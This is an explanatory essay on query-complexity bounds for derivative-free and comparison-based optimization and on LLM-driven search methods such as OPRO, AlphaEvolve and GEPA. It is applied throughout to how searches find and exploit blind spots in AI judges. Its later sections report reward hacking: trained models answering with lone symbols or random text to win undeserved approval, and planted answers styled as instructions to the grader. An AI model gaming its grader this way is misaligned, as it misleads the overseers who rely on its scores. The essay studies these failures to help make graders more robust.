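After k such pairs, the error is of order RG·√(d/k), where R is the size of the region to search and G is an upper bound on the function's steepness. With gradients, it would be RG/√k. Searching without gradients therefore increases the error by a factor of √d, or the number of queries needed for the same accuracy by a factor of d. Duchi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better in general. Scoring m points on each case reduces the factor in the error to √(d/m), so the disadvantage disappears once m reaches about d.

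With only one noisy score per case, the noise doesn't cancel, and the number of cases needed rises to at least order d²/ε². The same happens if most of the noise comes from the judge's own randomness, because that randomness differs between the two scores even when the question is the same.

Exact scores might let a search use fewer queries, because a score with unlimited decimal places could in principle carry any amount of information. Until this year, the best lower bound for exact scores was of order d queries at an error of order 1/√d, which is also the order a search needs with gradients. The best known algorithm, published by Protasov in 1996, needed about d² queries.

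*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) nearly closes this gap for deterministic searches, which make no random choices. In the worst case, these searches need at least on the order of d²/log d exact scores to reach an error of a small constant divided by √d.

The proof uses functions made of d/2 flat pieces, each with a hidden tilt. An imaginary opponent answers the queries without settling on one function, and for each piece it keeps the set of all tilts that fit the answers so far. Each query either removes one dimension from one of these sets or trims a thin slice of volume from some of them. The d/2 sets have d/2 dimensions each, so the search has about d²/4 dimensions to remove. If it stops well short of that, two functions with lowest points far apart still fit every answer, so any point the search returns is a bad answer for at least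 one of them.

An AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Pro, found the proof. The first version took 148 minutes and covered a target error of order 1/d³. Kerger checked that version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In a second session of 230 minutes, the model extended the result to errors of order 1/√d, and Kerger checked the extension by hand.

LLM optimizers usually make random choices, because language models sample their words. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that randomness doesn't remove the penalty for seeing only scores. Its lower bound on the number of tries a randomized search needs is of order d·min(d, 1/ε²), divided by a logarithm, and known algorithms come close to it.

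The following table compares these results for convex functions with steepness at most 1 on a ball of radius 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Feedback | Order of queries | d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 | d = 1,000, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | min(d, 1/ε²) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Exact scores | d·min(d, 1/ε²) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two scores on the same random case | d/ε² | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
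| One noisy score per random case | At least d²/ε² | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

Smooth functions, whose slope changes gradually, are easier to search precisely but carry the same kind of dimension penalty. For these, Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, proved a lower bound of

(d/4096)·min{d, √(LR²/ε)}

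exact scores, randomized search included. L limits how fast the slope can change, and R is the radius of a ball around the starting point that contains a best point. While the square root is the smaller term, halving the error takes only about 1.4 times as many queries, compared with 4 times for noisy scores. Cutting the dimension tenfold divides the bound by 10, or by 100 if d is the smaller term both before and after the cut.

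The bound levels off at order d² because it holds even for quadratic functions. A quadratic function of d settings has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients. A search can determine them all from the same number of well-chosen exact scores, then calculate the lowest point without further queries.

### Better or worse, pass or fail

On smooth convex functions, hiding a grader's scores and revealing only which of two candidates is better barely slows a search, even though a comparison carries far fewer bits than a score. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) gives a method that needs about d·√(LR²/ε) comparisons. This matches the best method using exact scores up to logarithmic factors, as long as LR²/ε is no more than d².

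Comparisons can show which way is downhill but not how steep the slope is, because doubling every score would leave every comparison unchanged. The method first compares the current point with nudged versions of it to learn whether each setting should go up or down. A knockout tournament then finds a setting whose effect on the score is at or near the largest, and further comparisons measure the effects of the other settings relative to it. Finally, the method compares points along the resulting direction to find how far to go.

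If each reply is right with some fixed probability p above 1/2, independently of earlier replies, the search can ask every question several times and take a majority vote. The number of repeats needed grows as 1/(p − 1/2)², so 60% accuracy requires about sixteen times as many repeats as 90% accuracy. This argument fails if reliability falls towards 1/2 for close pairs, as it does for the judge with a 5-point spread. Richtárik and Mahran leave that case open. Neither voting nor adding test cases corrects a consistent bias.

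Hiding the scores does make a search need more queries in some cases. Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons*, dropped the assumption that the function is convex or smooth. In the noisiest part of their setting, comparisons need at least about d times as many queries as noisy scores. This doesn't contradict Jamieson and colleagues, because their scores have fresh noise in every reply. In the newer paper, noisy scores can share their noise, as the scores of two prompts do when both are tested on the same question. A bare verdict with its own random error loses that advantage.

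Noise in a judge's verdicts can even reveal the size of the gap between two drafts, which a single verdict does not show. Chayti and colleagues compare the same pair repeatedly until the answer changes. A long run of identical answers suggests a large gap. Under a common model of noisy choice, they estimate the gap as τ·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r), where r is the length of the run and τ measures the noise. If a judge prefers draft A three times and then draft B, the estimate is 1.83τ in favour of A. A single estimate is rough, but on average it is exactly right. A judge that always gave the same verdict on a pair would not reveal the gap in this way.

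Pass/fail answers fit a slightly different problem, in which the search's objective is known and the grader reports only whether an output is acceptable. *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) studies a version of this with a linear objective and an unknown convex region of acceptable points. In the worst case, the search needs close to n² yes-or-no answers, and a known algorithm succeeds with about that many. So a search with only pass/fail feedback can still succeed, but it may need many queries when n is large.

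Language-model training gives some evidence from outside convex functions. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models reinforcement learning with a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers and rejects right ones. The outcome in this model depends on J, the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. Wrong answers eventually disappear if J is positive and become dominant if it is negative.

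Late in training, the share of wrong answers is about

√(δ(1 − δ)) / (ηJt),

where δ is the share of right answers that the checker rejects, η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. Suppose the checker rejects 10% of right answers. Raising the share of wrong answers that pass from 10% to 50% lowers J from 0.8 to 0.4, so training takes twice as long to reach the same low share of wrong answers. Rad and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks with random errors added to the rewards. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as the model predicts.

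The formula assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of passing. Errors that favour one kind of wrong answer are harder to handle. Suppose a checker passes 95% of right answers and 3% of most wrong ones, but always passes one rare kind of wrong answer. J is still about 0.9, yet that kind passes more often than right answers, so training could favour it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied checkers with naturally occurring flaws (weak software tests) and measured no overall growth in wrong answers. But it also reports that the effects were uneven, and warns that averages are too coarse for checking rewards.

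### From bowls to prose

A judge's score is unlikely to be a convex function of the text. Text is discrete, and changing one word may alter the score sharply or not at all. A judge may also score several unrelated kinds of essay highly, so a search can end up with a mediocre draft that no small edit improves. Chayti and colleagues' guarantee is weaker for this reason. Their search finds a point where the function is nearly flat, in a technical sense, which may be far from the best point.

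On such a surface, a blind spot can be far harder to find than the convex rates suggest. For example, a grader might give full marks to any essay containing one particular string of 20 lower-case letters and treat every other string as a typing error. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, and a near miss scores no better than any other wrong guess, so a search that sees only scores would almost certainly never find the right one.

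Other flaws are far easier to find, because a lower bound describes the hardest function of its type and an ordinary judge may be very different. Comparing one essay with a padded copy could be enough to expose a bias towards length. The figure of 100,000 exact scores for 1,000 settings therefore does not show that a judge is safe for the first 99,999. The theorems also bound the number of queries a search needs to get close to the top score, but quality can start to fall much earlier, as it did with the invented essay judge.

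In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) directly test a search on text that improves prompts using only a judge's choice between two outputs, without the right answers. The search concentrates its comparisons on pairs of promising prompts whose ranking is still uncertain, and occasionally has a language model rewrite the leading prompt. It had the highest accuracy of the methods compared on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On four question-answering tasks, it overtook an earlier method within a few rounds of 50 comparisons each. Better-or-worse judgments are evidently enough to make progress on text, and a few hundred can bring substantial gains.

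To measure how much the judge's errors hurt the search, Wu and colleagues fixed a pool of 20 prompts and replaced the judge with one that always picked the more accurate prompt. The search then found the best prompt by the fourth round. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the search's chosen prompt rose to second place on one task and to an average rank of about 2.5 on another. On a geometry task, it stayed between sixth and eighth place, and the judge picked the right answer only slightly more often than chance when two answers differed. A stronger judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was considerably more accurate and led the search to better prompts.

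The theorems predict slow progress when a judge barely beats a coin toss, which may partly explain the geometry result. But the search may also have been converging on the wrong prompt. When two prompts gave the same answer, the judge chose between them by the quality of the reasoning, so the prompt it chose most often may not have been the most accurate. If so, more comparisons would only have made the search settle more firmly on the wrong prompt. True quality would plateau in much the same way in both cases, so to tell them apart we would need to know how often the judge would choose each prompt in the long run.

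Dimension is the hardest quantity to carry over. A 300-word prompt has an astronomical number of possible versions, but a judge's score may depend on only a few features, such as length, headings, a confident tone, or a mention of each criterion. If ten features determine the score and the search can vary them directly, the relevant dimension is closer to ten than to the number of words. Reducing the dimension from 1,000 to 10 would divide the noisy-score lower bound by 100 and the bounds of order d² by 10,000.

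The search still has to discover which features matter, but a language model that can already predict fairly well what judges score highly could skip much of that work. We rarely know how many features a real judge responds to, or how they interact, so we can't choose a value for n and use these formulas to calculate a safe number of queries.

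## What changes when a language model proposes the candidates?

The query bounds for derivative-free search apply to algorithms that start with no information about where the best candidate lies and learn only from scores. A language model, by contrast, starts with useful information from training about what a good essay, prompt or program looks like, and it can use an explanation of why the last attempt failed. Either advantage can greatly reduce the number of queries needed, though not reliably.

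### From past scores to the next proposal

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) is the simplest of the well-known LLM optimizers. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used it to search for an instruction that would help a model solve school maths problems. At each step, the optimizer's prompt contains the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best, three example problems, and a request for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. The optimizer answers this prompt eight times to produce new instructions. The program scores them on about 260 training problems, adds them to the list and drops the weakest.

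The search started from "Let's solve the problem", which had an accuracy of about 60%. By the sixth step, after about 50 new instructions, it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. It took about 800 more instructions, until step 107, to find the best one, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%, two points higher.

Small changes in an instruction's wording had large effects on its score. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but an instruction that blended the two scored 49.4%. Yang and colleagues generate eight instructions per step partly because a single one could easily score poorly.

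OPRO can also search over numbers, but it does worse on larger problems. On the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), all three models tested found the best route in every ten-city case. With 50 cities, GPT-4's routes were on average 11% longer than the best and GPT-3.5's were 133% longer, compared with 9.8% for a simple hand-written rule. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

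AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches over computer programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a starting program, typically a naive one. The user usually also writes or supplies the evaluator, the code that scores each program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the search loop. AlphaEvolve samples earlier programs from a database and a prompt from a pool, and a language model writes a change to the code. The evaluator scores the result, and only correct programs with high scores go back into the database.

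*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. To keep the population varied, AlphaEvolve can divide it into "islands" that evolve mostly apart, or use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. The prompt can include several good programs so that the model can combine their ideas.

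GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) searches over prompts and makes the most use of written feedback. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch of tasks.
2. Collect the model's reasoning, its outputs, the scores and any text the evaluator produced, such as an error message or a list of failed rubric items.
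3. Give all of this to a language model, which works out what in the prompt led to the failures and rewrites it.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If it scores higher than the old one, test it on a validation set and add it to the pool.

To choose a prompt to revise, GEPA records which prompts score highest on each validation task. A prompt that leads on at least one task is eligible, unless another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Eligible prompts that lead on more tasks are more likely to be chosen. On four benchmarks, this rule raised average accuracy by 12.4 points, against 6.1 points for always revising the prompt with the highest average score. In an example run with the simpler rule, the search found one good idea and then used up its budget trying to improve on it.

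### What prior knowledge and written feedback are worth

Prior knowledge saves queries if it leads the search to try better candidates first. Suppose a judge overrates one of 1,000 features of writing. Testing the features in random order takes about 500 tries on average to find the overrated one. A language model that guesses well might find it within ten tries nine times out of ten.

The worst-case bound still holds in this example. A judge with a strange preference that no one has written about would be as hard to exploit as before, or harder if the model kept returning to the same guesses. But judges are language models trained on much the same kinds of text as the optimizer, so the two plausibly rate similar writing as impressive.

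Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, explain how LLM-driven search differs from classical search. A classical algorithm starts with no knowledge of the task and updates its internal state after every score. A language model's weights stay fixed during the search, and feedback reaches it only as text in the prompt, which gives the model more evidence but doesn't change how it interprets evidence.

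To test how much the prior matters, Redko and colleagues had models write kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips) in CUDA, which is common in public code, and in TVM IR, which is rarer. Over repeated rounds of feedback, the share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results generally rose in CUDA but fell in TVM IR. A classical tuning program beat the language model on about 70% of the kernels that had to handle unusually small inputs.

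The classical bounds assume that each reply is a score, a comparison or a verdict, so they don't cover written feedback. To measure the value of written feedback, Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that learns only from numerical scores. They tried to improve a small model, Qwen3 8B, on six benchmarks with each method.

| | Average score | Attempts per benchmark |
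|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45.2 | |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 24,000 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 3,936 on average |

GRPO beat GEPA on one benchmark, a set of competition maths problems, by 38% to 32%. GEPA matched GRPO's best validation scores after 243 to 1,179 attempts, most of which were used only to choose between prompts. If we count only the attempts that the model learned from, GEPA matched those scores after 6, 32, 102 and 179 attempts on four of the benchmarks.

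We can't attribute the whole difference to written feedback, because GRPO changes a model's weights while GEPA changes its prompts. When *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* limited GEPA to 250 calls, it usually kept its starting prompt, possibly in part because it tests prompts on a large validation set. Still, these results suggest that a search could need thousands fewer queries if the judge explains its scores or lists the criteria an answer failed.

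### A proof that the search succeeds eventually

In *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that an LLM-driven search much like OPRO eventually finds the best possible candidate. Each prompt shows the model the P best candidates so far with their scores, and the model writes P new ones. The intended application is radio networks, where a candidate is a short list of numbers, such as the power of each transmitter.

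The proof treats the search as a finite-state Markov chain, a process that moves randomly among a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The state is the list of P candidates in the prompt. The number of possible lists is finite because the model writes numbers with a fixed number of digits. For example, five candidates of three numbers each, with every number a whole number from 0 to 999, give 10⁴⁵ possible lists. The next list depends only on the current one because the rest of the prompt never changes.

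Lee and colleagues then sort the lists from best to worst. The program always keeps the P highest-scoring candidates, so it can only stay where it is or move to a better list, and once a list contains a best candidate, that candidate stays. The model samples its words at random, so from any list there is some chance that it writes a best candidate in the next round. If this chance is always at least p, the probability of still missing it after t rounds is at most

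(1 − p)^t,

which tends to zero as t grows, however small p is.

The paper contrasts this with a prompt that shows only the latest P candidates. The search can then lose a best candidate after finding it, so the chance that the list contains one stays below 1. But the program also keeps a separate record of the best candidate it has seen, and by the same reasoning, that record would eventually hold a best candidate under either rule. In practice, showing only the latest candidates gives the model worse examples to work from, and this rule did worse than random guessing in the experiments.

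A search that is guaranteed to succeed eventually may still need far more guesses than a real budget allows. A program that guesses at random and keeps its best guess has the same guarantee. If it had to choose three numbers from 0 to 999 and only one setting was best, it would need about 693 million guesses for an even chance of finding it. For the language model, the proof shows that the gap to the top score is eventually multiplied by some factor q each round, where q is the highest chance that a round brings no improvement, taken over all lists without a best candidate. We know only that q is below 1. If q is 0.9, the gap halves in about seven rounds, but if q is 0.999999, halving it takes about 693,000 rounds.

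Even the guarantee holds only if the model can write the winning candidate. Many systems block words to which the model assigns very low probability, and the proof assumes this never removes a number the search needs.

In simulations with three transmitters, five copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, each proposing five settings per round, reached 98% of the performance of a conventional method within 20 rounds, or 500 proposals. The theory predicts that L identical copies multiply the remaining gap by λ^L each round, where λ is the factor for one copy. For a small model called Falcon3-7B, the measured rates imply that the gap halved about every 53 rounds with one copy and every 11 rounds with five. But five copies make five times as many proposals per round, so running them in parallel saved time without reducing the total number of queries.

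### Three rates of improvement

Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, studied how quickly a search improves instead of where it ends. In their simplest model, a candidate is just a number, which is also its score. The search can do three things:

- Write from scratch, which gives a score Z drawn from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1.
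- Revise a candidate with score x, which gives μx + σ_M·Z.
- Combine candidates with scores x and y, which gives λ₁x + λ₂y + σ_R·Z.

The random number Z is new each time. The factor μ is the share of a candidate's score that survives an average revision, and λ₁ and λ₂ play the same role when the search combines two candidates. σ_M and σ_R set how much the results vary. The outcome depends on

α = min{1, (1 − μ)/σ_M, (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)/σ_R}.

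The theorem gives the expected best score after n queries under the best possible strategy, if each operation costs one query:

| Value of α | Expected best score after n queries |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | About √(2 log n)/α |
| 0 | Proportional to n |
| Below 0 | Exponential in n |

When α is above 0, revisions tend to lose part of what made the original good. To beat a best score of u, a new draft needs a Z of at least u, and a revision of the best candidate needs a Z of at least (1 − μ)u/σ_M. Both thresholds grow with u, so progress slows. With α = 1, which is as good as independent sampling, the formula gives a best score of about 3.0 after 100 queries and only 4.3 after 10,000. The formula is accurate only for very large n, and the exact averages for independent draws are 2.5 and 3.9. If revisions keep 90% of the score and σ_M is 0.5, α falls to 0.2. The best score is then eventually five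 times higher, but it grows just as slowly.

When μ = 1, an average revision scores the same as the original, so half of all revisions beat the original however good it already is. With σ_M = 0.1, revising the best candidate each time adds about 0.04 to the score per query, or 4 points after 100 queries and 400 after 10,000. When μ is above 1, an average revision raises the score by a fixed percentage. At 1% per revision, a score of 1 grows to 2.7 after 100 revisions and to about 10⁴³ after 10,000.

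No real score grows like that, since a judge that marks out of 100 can't give more than 100. The theorem also keeps μ fixed, whereas revisions tend to become less productive as drafts improve. A real search might therefore start in one of the fast regimes and end in the slow one. The theorem does show that a search can gain far more from revisions that reliably preserve earlier gains than from a larger number of fresh attempts.

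The same paper shows why a search may need to keep more than one good candidate. In its example, the answer is a hidden string of n zeros and ones, each candidate is an equation about the string, and combining two candidates adds their equations. A search that can store w candidates needs on the order of w + 2^(n−w) queries. For a string of length 40, that is a few dozen queries if the search can store 40 candidates and about a million if it can store only 20. The problem is artificial, but it gives some support for keeping a varied pool of candidates, as AlphaEvolve and GEPA do.

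### A blind spot with odds of one in a million

Suppose a language model's ordinary outputs hit a judge's blind spot once in a million draws. Testing the judge on 10,000 typical outputs would reveal the blind spot only about 1% of the time. If draws are independent and each hits the blind spot with probability p, an even chance of at least one hit takes about (ln 2)/p draws, or 693,000 here.

Now suppose the model sees the scores after every 100 draws, and this feedback triples the probability of a hit in the next round.

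| Round | Chance per draw | Total draws | Chance of a hit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.0009% | 300 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 500 | 1.2% |
| 7 | 0.07% | 700 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 800 | 28% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 900 | 63% |

Nine rounds, or 900 draws, give a better-than-even chance. The tripling is an invented figure, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. If feedback raised the probability by only 30% per round, the search would need 30 rounds, or 3,000 draws, still less than 1/200 of 693,000.

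This speed-up occurs only if partial progress towards the blind spot raises the score. Suppose a judge gives undeserved marks to essays full of technical terms, and top marks to essays that contain almost nothing else. Ordinary drafts vary a little in how technical they are, so the more technical ones score slightly higher, and the model can move further in that direction each round. Feedback doesn't help the model find an isolated flaw, such as full marks for one exact string of letters, so the search again needs 693,000 draws, or however many the odds require.

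Prior knowledge can help a model find even an isolated flaw, because it raises the starting odds. If a model has read about a weakness common to many judges and tries it in one of every thousand drafts on average, it has an even chance of trying it within 693 drafts, without any feedback. A written critique can have a similar effect if it mentions the feature that the judge overrates.

Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA, an LLM optimizer, to find an odd weakness in a model that was solving problems rather than grading. GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths without contradicting the task or omitting anything needed to solve it. The search settled on adding irrelevant trivia, which cut accuracy from 76% to 10%. In most cases, the model ended its response by copying a placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of giving an answer. Accuracy probably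 gave the search a gradual signal, since a prompt that causes a few extra failures scores better than one that causes none.

### How well language models actually search

Language models often search narrowly. Redko and colleagues gave three models 50 tries to find the lowest point of an unknown function, using only the allowed range and the results of earlier tries. They compared the models with CMA-ES, a classical algorithm that draws its guesses from a normal distribution and shifts and reshapes that distribution as results come in.

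| Type of function | Language model won | CMA-ES won |
|---|---|---|
| Two settings, many low points | 82 | 18 |
| Two settings, based on physical systems | 40 | 60 |
| Five settings, standard test set | 13 | 35 |

The language models tended to move in a fairly straight line from the best point they had found. On the physical problems, their tries covered 22% of the search area, averaged over the three models, compared with 71% for CMA-ES. This was enough when there were many low points, but not when the lowest was isolated. In a separate test, the models saw ten random points and proposed the next few. Their next proposal was always closest to the best point so far, even when the prompt asked them to act as a more exploratory optimizer.

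Language models can also get stuck in familiar patterns when they rewrite programs. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so no score steered the search. They counted the different structures each chain visited, ignoring details such as whether a turn went left or right. In 87% of 150 chains, the model visited fewer than 20 structures. A classical method that replaces random parts of the program visited about 143.

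The wording of the prompt greatly affected how many structures a model visited. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite visited 140 on average when asked for "exploratory modifications", about as many as the classical method, but only 1.7 when asked for "a small mutation". Models also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed on one structure for an entire chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225 in another. Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per prompt, and the programs were in a tiny purpose-built language. Reasoning increased variety in both models they tried with and without it, so low variety may be less of a problem in newer models.

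Narrow search can still succeed. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 72,000 candidates that 15 models produced on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing and finding equations that fit data. Models that produced more novel candidates did not get better results. The successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the search space, while weaker ones kept jumping between distant ideas.

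Two measures, a model's ability to solve the tasks without search and the average size of its changes, explained 20% of the variation in final results within tasks. Adding a third, how often a revision beat the candidates it started from, raised this to 37%. Zhang and colleagues also took a model that refined candidates well and replaced some of its proposals with those of a model that solved the task directly about as well but was worse at refining. Results got steadily worse on route planning and on a packing problem, and less consistently on prompt writing. The models were mostly from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

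These findings fit the theorem of Brandenberger and colleagues, in which the fast regimes require revisions that preserve the original's gains. They also suggest that a language model that refines well should efficiently exploit a gradual bias in a judge, such as a bias towards longer outputs, but may never try an unfamiliar kind of output that the judge would wrongly give full marks.

Developers can build more exploration into the software around the model. *AdaEvolve* (2026) tracks how much each population of programs has improved recently. When progress slows, it prompts the model for more unusual proposals and shifts effort to populations that are still improving. If all the populations stall, a separate language model suggests a different approach. By contrast, OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, follows a fixed schedule. On one circle-packing problem, it got stuck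 unless a person stopped it after 100 rounds and restarted it with different settings.

However, elaborate search may help less than it seems to. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary strategies, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve and EvoX, with repeatedly asking the same model, GPT-5 mini, for a new program. Each proposal in an evolutionary search used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, mainly because the prompt has to include earlier programs. When both methods used the same number of tokens, and programs that exploited flaws in the scoring were removed, evolution led by no more than 5% on 12 of 15 combinations of task and strategy, including one where it was slightly behind.

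Evolution led by 23% to 28% in the other three combinations, all of which involved the Heilbronn problem. This problem asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle between any three of them as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute the lead to the task, in which a good program can be improved through a long series of edits. The comparison ended while the evolutionary searches were still improving, which somewhat favours independent sampling.

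The person running a search pays for tokens, but the grader's exposure depends on how many queries it receives. For the same number of tokens, independent sampling sends the grader about six times as many candidates as evolution does, so a limit on queries restricts sampling more. Even with equal numbers of candidates, evolution led by at most 6% on those 12 combinations.

Results also vary a good deal between runs of the same search. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran each of three search strategies 40 times per task, for 200 rounds each time, and worked out how best to divide a smaller budget between runs. With about 800 proposals on a task of scheduling work for language models, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. On another task, EvoX ranked last when judged on a single run and first when judged on the best of 40.

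This makes a single trial search a poor test of a grader. On one task, only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with a program that exploited a gap in the scoring, but that program scored about four times as high as any earlier result. If each run has a 5% chance of finding such a flaw, a tester needs 14 runs for a better-than-even chance of seeing it.

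## Which of a grader's mistakes are found first?

A search can exploit a grader's mistake only if it produces outputs that the grader scores too highly. An essay judge might give full marks to a page of semicolons, but the search can't exploit this if the model never writes such a page. A model that ends every essay by praising it also gains nothing if the praise doesn't raise the judge's score.

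Tests of a grader usually measure only its false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs of a given kind that it accepts as good. Models differ in how often they write such outputs, so a grader can work well with one model and fail with another.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a result that tests of the judge alone could not explain. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on maths problems. A rule-based program checked each answer, and a small language model acted as judge, rechecking the ones the program rejected. The judge was an ordinary DeepSeek model in one run and the same model with extra training in checking answers in another.

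The extra training made the judge more accurate. Among answers that the program had rejected, the judge now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 steps of training a model against the judge, the judge's scores jumped, while scores from GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as an independent check, showed no similar rise and later fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text.

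This didn't happen with the original judge, although it had similar weaknesses. The original judge accepted 24% of answers made of empty symbols and 21% of random text, compared with 30% and 11% for the retrained judge. Huang and colleagues suspected that the model being trained wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge.

### Frequency times acceptance

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed that a model first exploits the mistake with the highest exposure:

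exposure = N × p × FPR

The exposure of a given type of bad output is N × p × FPR, where N is the number of outputs in each training step, p is the share of outputs that are of that type, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that type. Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. With 256 outputs per step, a type that makes up 2% of outputs and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, while one that makes up 0.2% of outputs and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.5.

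Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 kinds of empty answer to maths problems, 13 of them from the earlier study by Huang and colleagues. An empty answer has no real working or result. It may be a stray symbol, random characters, a bare claim to be correct, or text written to look like an instruction to the grader.

Their small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses were of any of the 14 kinds. Even a judge that accepted every one of them would have given a total exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the empty answers in the model's training data, which also let them vary frequency independently of the judge. The experiment had four steps:

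1. Measure acceptance. They showed each judge a fixed example of each kind on 471 problems and recorded how often it passed. They used the exact text that they later planted, because acceptance of one example can differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for its kind.
2. Plant the answers. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with empty ones. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. Three versions of the model rotated these shares, so every kind appeared once at each level.
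3. Measure frequency. They sampled 4,000 responses from each version on each set of problems, calculated the exposure of every kind, and recorded it before training.
4. Train. The model then went through 300 steps of GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem. Each step used eight answers to each of 32 problems, and the judge's verdict was the only reward.

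A rule-based program, hidden from the model, checked which answers were actually correct. Every ten steps, the model answered 100 test problems twice. For each kind of empty answer, Lyu and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were wrong answers of that kind that the grader accepted. They counted the kind as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points at two tests in a row.

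There were 36 main runs. Four judges each took part in six, one for each combination of three model versions and two problem sets, easy and hard. Lyu and colleagues held back three more judges to see whether the result carried over, and each of these took part in three runs on hard problems. The last three runs were controls with nothing planted. The judges differed a good deal in what they accepted. xVerify accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger judge, accepted essentially one kind, but on 85% of problems.

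### Twelve out of twelve

The model exploited the grader in 12 of the main runs. The kind of empty answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six.

| Predictor | Named the first kind exploited | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |
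| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Can't distinguish kinds | 0.379 |

The last column gives AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen exploited kind above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These figures cover the 24 runs with the first four judges. The false-positive rate alone has nearly as high an AUROC as exposure because it rules out the many kinds that a judge almost never accepts, but it is much worse at choosing among the remaining kinds. In five of the 12 runs, the kind that the model exploited first had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

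A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading guide to its risk of being exploited. The calculation treated less accurate judges as riskier, so a result below 0.5 means that the more accurate judges tended to be the ones exploited. Ordinary answers include hardly any of the outputs that exploit judges, so accuracy on them reveals little about a judge's blind spots.

Exposure can also explain the puzzle of the two DeepSeek judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. The retrained judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and an opening phrase with nothing after it on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original judge. On hard problems, the model being trained learned to exploit the retrained judge in all three runs and the original in one.

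In that run, the original judge's highest exposure was 1.92 undeserved rewards per step, the lowest value at which exploitation occurred in any main run. Of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted answers, 13 had a highest exposure of at least 1.92. Twelve of these ended in exploitation, and none of the other eight did. The cutoff comes from the runs with the first four judges, so the nine runs with the held-back judges are a better test. It classified eight of the nine correctly.

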